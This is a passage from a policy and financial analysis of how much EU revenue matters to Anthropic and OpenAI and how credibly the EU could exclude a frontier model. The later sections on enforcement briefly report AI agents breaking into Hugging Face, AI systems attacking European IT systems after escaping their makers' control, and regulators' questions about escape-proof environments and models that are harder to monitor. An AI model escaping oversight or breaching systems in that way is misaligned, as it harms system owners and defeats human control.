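| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | May 2026 to May 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice |

The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of Anthropic's commitments at the time, and average roughly $34 billion a year. Losing a market would not entitle Anthropic to pay less. The total could grow, because the table of obligations leaves out another $125–150 billion of Google's chips that Anthropic expects to buy between 2028 and 2031.

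Anthropic has some flexibility outside these contracts. It could give notice on its SpaceX deal, which costs $15 billion a year. It also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it left Europe, it could let some of those rentals lapse, so it probably wouldn't have to pay for idle machines.

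The saving would be small, though. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. Partners keep roughly another 12%, assuming, as before, that they take a quarter of the sales they handle. Together these costs would imply a contribution margin of about 73%, well above the 50% assumed so far. At that margin, leaving the EU would cost Anthropic $5.4 billion a year. But the 15% depends on how Anthropic divides shared machines between customers and research, and expensive short-term rentals have probably raised it since June, so the calculations below keep the more cautious 50%.

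### Can cash replace European sales?

On 30 September, Anthropic had $146.7 billion available, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in undrawn credit. The money from the listing raises that to about $264 billion, 3.7 times the next year's commitments. But Google and AMD paid for $12.5 billion of their shares with financing they had already promised, as Zinner explains, so Anthropic can draw that much less from them later.

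Much of this cash already has a use. The table assumes that Anthropic's revenue and non-computing costs stay at third-quarter levels through 2030, and that the EU supplies 11% of revenue. It excludes tax, interest and any new computing contracts.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | With the EU | Without the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, investments and credit on 30 September | $147 billion | $147 billion |
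| Money from the listing | $117 billion | $117 billion |
| Revenue | $288 billion | $257 billion |
| Compute commitments | −$452 billion | −$452 billion |
| Other costs | −$96 billion | −$93 billion |
| Left at the end of 2030 | $4 billion | −$24 billion |

In this case, Anthropic would need its European sales to pay its bills. The case is pessimistic, since Anthropic is still growing. At revenue of $80 billion a year, Sacra's estimate of the pace in October, Anthropic would have about $50 billion left with EU sales and $17 billion without them. Because its bills are fixed, European sales matter most to Anthropic when business is bad.

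Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. This makes a cash crisis less likely, but if Anthropic could only just afford its commitments in a bad year, it has less room to give up a market voluntarily.

### OpenAI's larger losses

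OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, on revenue of $10 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

Suppose OpenAI gets 14% of its $50 billion run-rate revenue from the EU and keeps half of it after direct costs. Leaving the EU would then raise its yearly loss by $3.5 billion, or 8%, from about $44 billion to about $47 billion. Investors who already cover $44 billion could probably cover that too, which supports the view that Europe hardly matters to a company funded by investors.

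OpenAI still has to persuade those investors, however. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its run rate barely changed between September and November, so losing Europe would have meant a 14% fall in the middle of a funding round. Because OpenAI doesn't earn enough to cover its costs, it couldn't wait for sales to recover and would have to sell shares at whatever price investors then offered.

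In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and newspapers reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion over five years. OpenAI has published nothing like Anthropic's filing, and the terms for cancelling those contracts don't seem to be public. Without those terms, outsiders can't calculate how long OpenAI's cash would last if it lost a market.

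### What a dollar of sales is worth to investors

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026)). The day before, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold about 19% more shares than that, for $81.3 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion in a private sale.

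At that price, investors valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If that multiple stayed the same, losing the EU's estimated 8 to 14% of sales would cut the company's value by $120–210 billion. The same method gives a loss of $125–225 billion for OpenAI, based on its $1.25 trillion valuation and an EU share of 10 to 18%.

Investors are paying about 44 times Anthropic's yearly contribution, so a compliance bill of $100 million a year would take about $4.4 billion off its value. Leaving the EU would take off about $165 billion if the EU provides 11% of its revenue, which is 37 times as much. The yearly costs, $3.7 billion and $0.1 billion, have the same ratio, so converting them into market value doesn't change which choice is better.

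The assumption of a constant multiple could be wrong in either direction. Investors pay 22 times revenue because they expect fast growth, so they might forgive a one-time loss if sales elsewhere kept growing. Or they might take an exit from Europe as a sign that Britain, Japan or Canada could be next, and pay a lower multiple for all remaining revenue. A fall from 22 to 21 would reduce the valuation by about another $60 billion.

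Anthropic's market value can also change by $150 billion in ordinary trading. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). They closed at about $97, 17% above the offer price, and fell about 8% to $88.91 the next day. That fall removed roughly $150 billion from Anthropic's value, though its sales can hardly have changed overnight. Executives who watch such swings might worry less about a loss of that size, but a loss caused by leaving Europe would be more likely to last.

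### Whether investors care where revenue comes from

There seems to be no public evidence that any large investor in Anthropic or OpenAI prefers revenue from one region over another. Anthropic's investors include GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, which will keep its stake after the IPO (CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026)). Qatar's sovereign fund joined a funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined another in February 2026. These investors might want data centres or early access to models for their own countries, but it's hard to see why they would want Anthropic to sell less in Germany.

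An investor who cares only about profit should value a dollar of revenue from Frankfurt as much as one from Dallas, provided both are equally likely to recur next year and grow. European revenue probably has slightly weaker growth prospects, but it helps to spread risk, since a recession or a change of government in the United States wouldn't hit all of the company's customers at once.

Investors would have trouble imposing their views on Anthropic. The shares that the seven companies bought in the private sale carry no general voting rights. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, also hold such shares. The seven founders control 50.1% of the general vote through a single share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. Unhappy investors can sell their shares, which matters because Anthropic pays staff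 partly in shares and may want to sell more, but they can't order it to stay in Europe or leave.

Investors that are also suppliers have the clearest interest in European sales. The seven buyers in Anthropic's conditional $26 billion placement were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so its revenue pays for their products as well as supporting the value of their shares in the company. Google and Microsoft also earn fees when they resell Claude. Sales through the big cloud providers' marketplaces made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

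Lenders also have reason to care whether a company keeps its European customers. The research group Epoch AI explains that lenders have little evidence of how a young company like Anthropic would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation, so they would normally charge it more to borrow. Google and Broadcom reduce that cost by agreeing to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. A company that had just lost a market in a dispute with a regulator would probably have to offer lenders better terms on its next loan.

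Even a small change in those terms would cost more than compliance. Forkast puts the debt behind Anthropic's chip leases at $71 billion. One extra percentage point of interest would cost $710 million a year, seven times the assumed compliance bill. Anthropic wouldn't pay the increase on leases it has already signed, but most of its future capacity depends on someone's willingness to finance it.

### When capacity is scarce

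The best reason to think that European revenue matters less than its size suggests is that computing capacity is scarce. If customers elsewhere are waiting for capacity, a company that leaves Europe can serve them with the machines that used to serve Europeans. The original break-even formula leaves this out, because it assumes that the company loses the contribution from its European sales and gets nothing in return. Anthropic would have little technical trouble reassigning its machines, since its models run on four kinds of chip and it can move work between them according to price and performance.

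Suppose the new customers pay a fraction d less than the Europeans did. The costs of running the machines stay the same, so leaving costs the company only d × s × R, where s is the EU share of revenue and R is worldwide revenue. Staying costs it C in compliance. If EU rules also drive away a fraction g of worldwide sales, the company can refill that capacity at the same discount, which costs d × g × R. Leaving and staying are then equally good when

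s* = C/(dR) + g

The formula is the same as before, with d in place of the contribution margin m. The table uses Anthropic's $67.8 billion a year, $100 million in compliance costs, an 11% EU share and no loss outside Europe.

| What happens to the capacity that served Europeans | Lost per dollar of EU revenue | Yearly cost of leaving | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays for it and leaves it idle | $1.00 | $7.5 billion | 0.15% |
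| Anthropic saves the cost of it (the original formula) | $0.50 | $3.7 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic resells it for 30% less | $0.30 | $2.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic resells it for 10% less | $0.10 | $0.75 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic resells it for 2% less | $0.02 | $0.15 billion | 7.4% |

The idle case leaves out partners' fees, which Anthropic would save by leaving the EU. At a 10% discount, the break-even share is five times as high as before, but still far below the 8 to 14% of revenue that Anthropic probably earns there. The paperwork alone would justify giving up an 11% share only if the discount fell below about 1.3%. Anthropic would therefore still comply with the present rules during a severe shortage, as long as they cost it little outside Europe.

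The shortage matters much more for rules that affect the product everywhere. The formula assumes that other customers replace the ones EU rules drive away. But if a rule made the model weaker, every customer might pay less, and the company couldn't escape that by finding new ones. The last term then becomes g/d. At a 10% discount, a rule that lowered prices worldwide by just 1% would raise the break-even share to 11.5%, which is within Anthropic's range. In the original formula, reaching that share took a loss of about 8% of worldwide revenue.

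A shortage also limits what the EU can gain from fines. The largest fine on a year's turnover at this pace is $2.0 billion, while leaving would cost $0.75 billion a year at a 10% discount. A company that expected the largest fine every year would do better to leave, whereas without a shortage it would do better to stay.

Google has a ready buyer for any computing capacity it frees, because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. But renting out chips brings in much less than selling the AI service that runs on them, so Google would recover only part of the revenue from a Gemini product it withdrew. Meta, which sells hardly any AI, could use freed capacity for the systems that choose ads, where the gains would be hard to measure.

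### Is a 10% discount realistic?

The 10% is an assumption, but some evidence supports it. Anthropic acknowledged earlier in 2026 that surging demand had caused "inevitable strain" on its service at peak times (Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*). It also rented that $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which a company with spare chips wouldn't do, since Anthropic says this computing costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

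When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds paid 10% more to have the work done in a particular region, such as the EU. If Anthropic moved capacity from those customers to others who didn't mind where the work was done, it would lose that premium, or about 9% of what the first group pays. Many European customers don't pay the premium, so the loss from moving their capacity could be close to zero.

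Other evidence suggests that the true discount is larger. Anthropic has been cutting its prices, and The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Companies with more buyers than they could serve would have little reason to cut prices, although they may do it to keep customers from a rival.

Losing European customers would free some capacity at hours when few Americans want it, since 9 a.m. in Frankfurt is 3 a.m. in New York. Customers in Asia could use some of that capacity, because it is then late afternoon in Tokyo. But the strain came at peak times, and capacity freed outside the peak is worth less.

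The strongest reason for doubt is how Anthropic uses its computing. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, according to Kahn, about four times what serving customers cost. If many customers had been waiting to pay nearly as much as Europeans do, Anthropic could have used research machines to serve them and earned more than six dollars for each dollar of computing. It may have judged the research worth even more, or there may have been fewer such customers than the reports of strain suggest.

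If few customers were waiting, Anthropic would mainly use the freed capacity to replace expensive short-term rentals. If those rentals cost twice as much as its other capacity, leaving would save about 30 cents in rent and 12 cents in partners' fees for each dollar of European revenue lost, so d would be nearly 60%. The real figure is probably between 10% and 60%, and likely nearer the top, because new customers take time to find and must come from places the sales staff aren't already reaching.

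### How long the shortage could last

Anthropic will probably remain short of capacity through 2027. The $70.7 billion that falls due in the year to September 2027 is about 1.8 times its current spending on computing, which ran at $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, so even slower growth could fill the new capacity within a year. Some of that capacity may also arrive late, since Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

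Amodei's cautious planning also makes shortages more likely. If a company buys enough capacity for a scenario near the 10th percentile, demand will exceed that capacity about nine times out of ten. Amodei said that a shortfall could send customers to competitors, and that he was accepting this risk to avoid bills the company couldn't pay. Anthropic has signed many contracts since then, including the $45 billion deal with the data-centre company Nscale, and may now be planning for higher growth.

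The outlook after 2027 is less certain, because the compute bills will average $117 billion a year and Anthropic itself expects its growth to slow. If revenue stalled at $100 billion, for instance, Anthropic would have more computing capacity than its customers needed and would still owe the cloud companies their minimum payments. Losing a European customer would then cost it nearly the full price that customer paid. The EU's leverage over Anthropic could therefore be lowest in 2027 and rise sharply a year or two later, even if the law and Europe's share of sales stayed the same.

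### Data centres in Europe

A data centre in Europe ties a company to the region less than it might seem to, because it can also serve customers elsewhere. A signal takes less than a tenth of a second to travel from Europe to New York and back, which hardly matters when a model needs several seconds to answer. The AI Act's model duties apply to selling in the EU, so a company could stop selling to Europeans and keep using its European data centres for everyone else.

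Anthropic has little reported capacity in Europe. Forkast describes a six-year, $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of hydroelectric-powered capacity in Norway, which is outside the EU. The agreement is about 1% of Anthropic's total commitments, but it suggests that cheap electricity can bring AI companies to Europe regardless of how many customers they have there.

Google and Meta own large data centres in the EU. Google's are in Belgium, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark, and Meta's are in Ireland, Sweden and Denmark. The companies built them mainly for search, video and social networks, and couldn't move them if a dispute over AI went badly. National governments also control the permits and grid connections the companies need to expand. Owning property in the EU makes fines easier to collect too, because a court can seize it far more easily than money held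 in California.

Data centres can tie AI companies to Europe when customers there insist on local processing. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often want their data to stay in the EU, so a company that wants their business needs machines there, either its own or a partner's. If the company left the European market, it would lose any premium those customers paid, but it could still use the machines for others. It would lose little by doing so during a shortage of computing capacity. If capacity were plentiful, it might find no one else who needed the machines, and a multi-year lease would then give it a reason to stay.

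## Would the EU really shut a frontier model out of its market?

The EU might well restrict a single dangerous model for a few months, if its maker refused to fix it and rival models stayed on sale. It is much less likely to shut out a whole company for a year, and shutting out all the American companies at once is hard to imagine.

Complying with the present rules pays for Anthropic if it sees even a 3% chance of exclusion from the EU. On the earlier figures, complying costs about $0.1 billion, while a year without the EU would cost about $3.7 billion in contribution. A rule that also drove away 2% of Anthropic's worldwide sales would cost it about $0.78 billion a year, with $0.68 billion in lost contribution added to the $0.1 billion for complying. Obeying that rule would pay only if the chance of exclusion were at least 21% ($0.78 billion ÷ $3.7 billion), and the EU has so far given companies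 little reason to think exclusion is that likely.

### What Europeans would lose

How much Europe would lose by shutting out a frontier model depends mostly on which other models stay on sale. A German software firm that lost access to Anthropic's models could switch to OpenAI's or Google's, probably within weeks, but if it lost access to all American models, it would be left with Mistral's models and open-weight ones.

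The table below uses invented percentages to show how much this matters. It assumes EU customers spend $7.5 billion a year on Anthropic's models, $7 billion on OpenAI's and $3 billion on Google's, all near the middle of the earlier estimates. It also assumes that each dollar buys work worth $3 to the customer, and that the substitutes cost the same. The last column uses the earlier 50% contribution margin.

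| What leaves the EU for a year | What customers can still use | Value lost | Loss to European customers | Loss to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newest model | Its older models and all its rivals | 5% of Claude's | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| All of Anthropic's models | OpenAI, Google and others | 10% of Claude's | $2.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| All models from the three companies | Mistral and open-weight models | 40% of the total | $21 billion | $8.8 billion |

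If one company has to leave, it loses more than its customers do, because they can switch to its rivals. If all three leave, Europe loses more than twice as much as the companies do. The EU can therefore threaten the companies one at a time far more credibly than it can threaten the whole industry. This depends on how close the rivals' models are in quality. If Claude were so far ahead that customers lost 30% of its value by switching, Europe would lose $6.8 billion, much more than Anthropic would. The table also excludes the one-time cost of rewriting and retesting software.

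Europe briefly lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the US export order led Anthropic to switch them off. The episode is a weak measure of the damage a withdrawal would do. Anthropic had released both models only on 9 June, as DW reported, three days before the order, so few European businesses can have come to rely on them. Businesses went back to older Claude models for less than three weeks.

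The loss was more serious in cybersecurity. Anthropic had given an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some American firms, including Cisco, kept the preview during the shutdown, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. For a defender, the next best model isn't an adequate substitute if attackers have something better. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had got access, three months late.

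European politicians reacted with alarm when Anthropic halted access to its top AI models, and Euronews quoted the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline (*Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). Austria asked the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*), so it doesn't seem eager to ban the company's models itself.

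### Could Mistral and open-weight models fill the gap?

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier than European models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The benchmarks behind this estimate probably overstate how good the open models are somewhat, but a bank that uses AI to summarise documents would hardly notice a lag of that size, though a software company whose agents work unsupervised for hours would notice it much more.

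Mistral has a problem of scale as well as quality. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2026 that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion that year. On the figures above, EU customers spend about $14.5 billion a year with Anthropic and OpenAI, so Mistral would have to grow more than tenfold to take over that business. It would need chips to do so, and most AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company.

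The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a ministry would find it hard to justify switching to one if the EU had withdrawn a model such as Claude on safety grounds. Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't signed the Code of Practice at the start of 2026, and the AI Act applies to their models too. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025.

Most European customers would also run any replacement model on American cloud services. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers about 15%. An order under the AI Act would leave those cloud services running, but it would affect products that companies build on the model. For example, Microsoft's office software has an assistant that uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so ministries that never signed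 a contract with either company would lose features they use.

### Why better models make exclusion costlier

The balance of losses from a shutout could move against the EU even if the revenue figures didn't change. Suppose Anthropic's EU share stays at 11% and European spending on Claude stays at $7.5 billion, but better models raise the value of the work each dollar buys from $3 to $6. Anthropic would still lose $3.7 billion by being shut out, but European customers' loss would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.5 billion.

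As models improve, their value to customers is likely to grow faster than spending on them because competition pushes prices down, as with Anthropic's price cuts in 2026. Customers also give better models more of their work, which makes switching slower. If progress speeds up, a substitute that is three months behind will have a larger gap in capability.

But stronger models can also do more damage, so Europe gains more by keeping an unsafe one out. An open letter to EU leaders made this case in November 2026. Its signatories included The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems after their makers lost control of them. Losing $4.5 billion in a year might seem worth accepting to keep out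 a model that had done something like that, but never to punish a missing document.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU's main retreat on AI so far concerns high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) described the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's researchers updated this October, instead gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the June votes.

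| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties and enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 and 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people | None | 2 December 2026 |

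The official reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The Commission had asked Europe's two standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and points companies to the Code instead.

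In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gave itself more time. The delay matters for the EU's credibility because a company that has seen it postpone its rules once may expect it to do so again.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States has repeatedly threatened the EU over its digital laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose "substantial additional" tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital market rules, and to limit exports of American chips to them. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. A month later, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US trade office threatened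 fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among them.

The Supreme Court weakened one of these threats in February 2026, when it ruled that an emergency-powers law doesn't let the president impose tariffs. Some trade laws still do, including one aimed at foreign practices that discriminate against American companies. The threat over chips may be the most serious for AI, since Europe would need those chips to replace the models it shut out.

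It is hard to prove why the EU made any particular decision, but the public record gives some idea.

| EU decision | European reasons | American pressure | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a proposed AI liability law, February 2025 | The Commission saw no prospect of agreement | Vice President JD Vance attacked European tech rules in Paris the same day | Unclear |
| Publishing the Code of Practice, July 2025 | Model duties were about to begin | The US mission had asked the Commission to drop the draft | The EU went ahead anyway |
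| Fining Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology, September 2025 | A long-running competition case | The EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up the decision over tariff fears | Pressure delayed it for a few days |
| Delaying the high-risk rules, 2025–2026 | Missing standards, and requests from European companies | American officials and companies also wanted looser rules | Mostly European reasons |
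| Keeping the dates for model rules, 2026 | Concern about powerful models | American companies had the most to gain from a delay | Little sign that pressure worked |

The last two rows are the most informative. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Omnibus then delayed the rules that most burden European manufacturers, banks and employers, and left unchanged those that most burden American AI developers. If Washington had been the main influence, we would expect roughly the opposite. This is still weak evidence about enforcement, because a regulator that wants to avoid a quarrel can keep its rules and enforce them lightly.

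### The AI Office's first months

The team that enforces the model rules is small. It had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September, the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI Office's safety unit (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). More than 30 companies received information requests in August, so the unit has roughly one person for each.

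The Office has been quite active for its size. Besides sending those requests, it opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

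The Commission has also started to mention withdrawal in public. Asked on 11 September about the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

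None of this has yet cost a company any revenue. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model, though four months is a short time for a regulator. The incidents it is asking about would also make an awkward first case, since the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Constantin writes that lawyers told Euronews' reporter this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act's reach. Still, OpenAI evidently took the Act seriously, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that the company notified the EU of the hack under it. If the Commission lost such a case in court, its later threats would be less credible, so it has a reason to wait for a clearer breach.

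### Lack of will or lack of alternatives?

Bradford thinks enforcement is the EU's weak point. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she argues that its laws have often changed companies' behaviour less than intended because regulators enforced them slowly or timidly. She attributes Europe's lack of leading technology companies to fragmented national markets, scarce risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent, rather than to regulation. On this view, the EU's market is big enough to provide leverage, and the Commission could use that leverage if governments backed it.

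The staffing figures support her. Doubling a 40-person unit at €150,000 per person would cost €6 million a year, well under 1% of the largest fine Anthropic could face at its present size. Hiring evaluators wouldn't provoke tariffs or cut off Europeans' access to chatbots. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has said that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

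Government responses to Grok, xAI's chatbot, support the same conclusion. In January 2026 people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within days and restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards, while the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. Indonesia and Malaysia are far smaller markets than the EU, and neither has a leading AI company. They acted faster mainly because they were willing to, although the EU's slower procedure also protects companies from arbitrary bans.

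Critics respond that the EU's willingness to shut out a model depends on having alternatives. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and that the EU relied on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Critics argue that a government this dependent can't threaten to do without them, and that its own businesses will be the first to object if it tries. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the general problem "weaponized interdependence", in which a state that controls the central points of a network can cut others off from it. The US government controls such points in AI, as the June order showed, while the EU controls very few.

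The Commission's hesitation lends this some support. The New York Times found from more than 20 interviews that von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks if other countries didn't follow. Earlier in September she had called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), but one regulator can't bring that about alone.

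Critics are right that banning all the leading models would hurt Europe more than the companies. Their argument is much weaker for a ban on a single company, because its competitors would take its customers. It also doesn't explain why the Office has so few people. Europe's dependence on the models probably limits how far the EU could go, but the EU seems to have stopped well short of that limit so far because it lacks political support.

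### Steps short of a ban

**Restricting one model.** The EU has already forced a company to withdraw part of a product. In April 2024 the Commission said it would suspend a scheme in TikTok Lite that rewarded users with vouchers for watching videos, because it might be addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme itself two days later, before the Commission had issued an order, and that August it made a binding promise not to bring it back. The Commission's threat was credible because European users would lose only the vouchers and keep the app.

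A restriction on Anthropic's newest model would work in a similar way. If a new model adds 30% to sales, six months without it would cost Anthropic about $0.56 billion in contribution. An 18% chance of that loss would be enough to make the present paperwork worth doing. But even a certain restriction wouldn't make it worth complying with the rule that drives away 2% of worldwide sales, which costs Anthropic $0.78 billion a year in contribution and paperwork.

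How firmly the Commission asks may also matter. Anthropic resisted the Trump administration's requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to Politico (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but switched it off promptly once it had a binding order. The AI Act gives the Commission a power between these two, a formal request with a fine for ignoring it. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU describes this power as a threat of "even bans", which somewhat overstates it.

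Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which gives it a second way to act against the service. That law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's ceiling, and lets a court temporarily block access to a service as a last resort. It covers how ChatGPT affects its users but gives the Commission no say over how OpenAI trains or secures its models.

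**Procurement conditions.** Public bodies can already refuse to buy from a company that breaks the rules. If they account for 5 to 10% of Anthropic's EU sales, as assumed earlier, losing them would cost it $190–370 million a year in contribution, more than the assumed cost of complying. The EU has begun to use purchasing for related ends. In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services and scored suppliers partly on how exposed they were to foreign control.

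The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows that a government will stop buying from a frontier AI company when it can buy from rivals. Anthropic kept growing, though, so exclusion works best when complying would cost the company little. An EU-wide exclusion would also need some coordination, because 27 governments and thousands of local authorities do their own buying.

A fine costs European customers nothing, so the Commission risks only American retaliation. It has accepted that risk several times, most clearly when it fined Google in September 2025 and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. But a first fine under the AI Act on the scale of the first ones under the Digital Markets Act would cost Anthropic less than complying does. A larger fine, or a series that grew with each refusal, would be a more credible threat than a ban and would do Europe no more harm than a small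 one. The open letter to EU leaders calls for this kind of escalation, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their computing and test results.

**Acting with other countries.** If Britain joined an exclusion, the share of Anthropic's revenue at stake would rise from about 11% to perhaps 14%, assuming that British customers spend 50% more on Claude, relative to economic output, than EU customers do. Exclusion would then cost Anthropic about $4.75 billion a year in contribution instead of $3.7 billion, so the chance of exclusion needed to enforce the same $0.78 billion rule would fall from 21% to 16%. If every country outside the United States took part, exclusion would cost about $11 billion a year, since those countries supply a third of Anthropic's revenue, and a 7% chance would be enough. Joint action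 would also make retaliation harder, because Washington would have to punish several allies at once.

Britain has no law like the AI Act, so it would need other grounds for excluding a model. Its AI Security Institute is a strong testing body, though, and shared test results could make up for some of the AI Office's shortage of staff. Broader cooperation is at an early stage. The EU has backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, though Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. A monitoring body wouldn't exclude models itself, but its findings would make it easier for several governments to restrict the same model at once.
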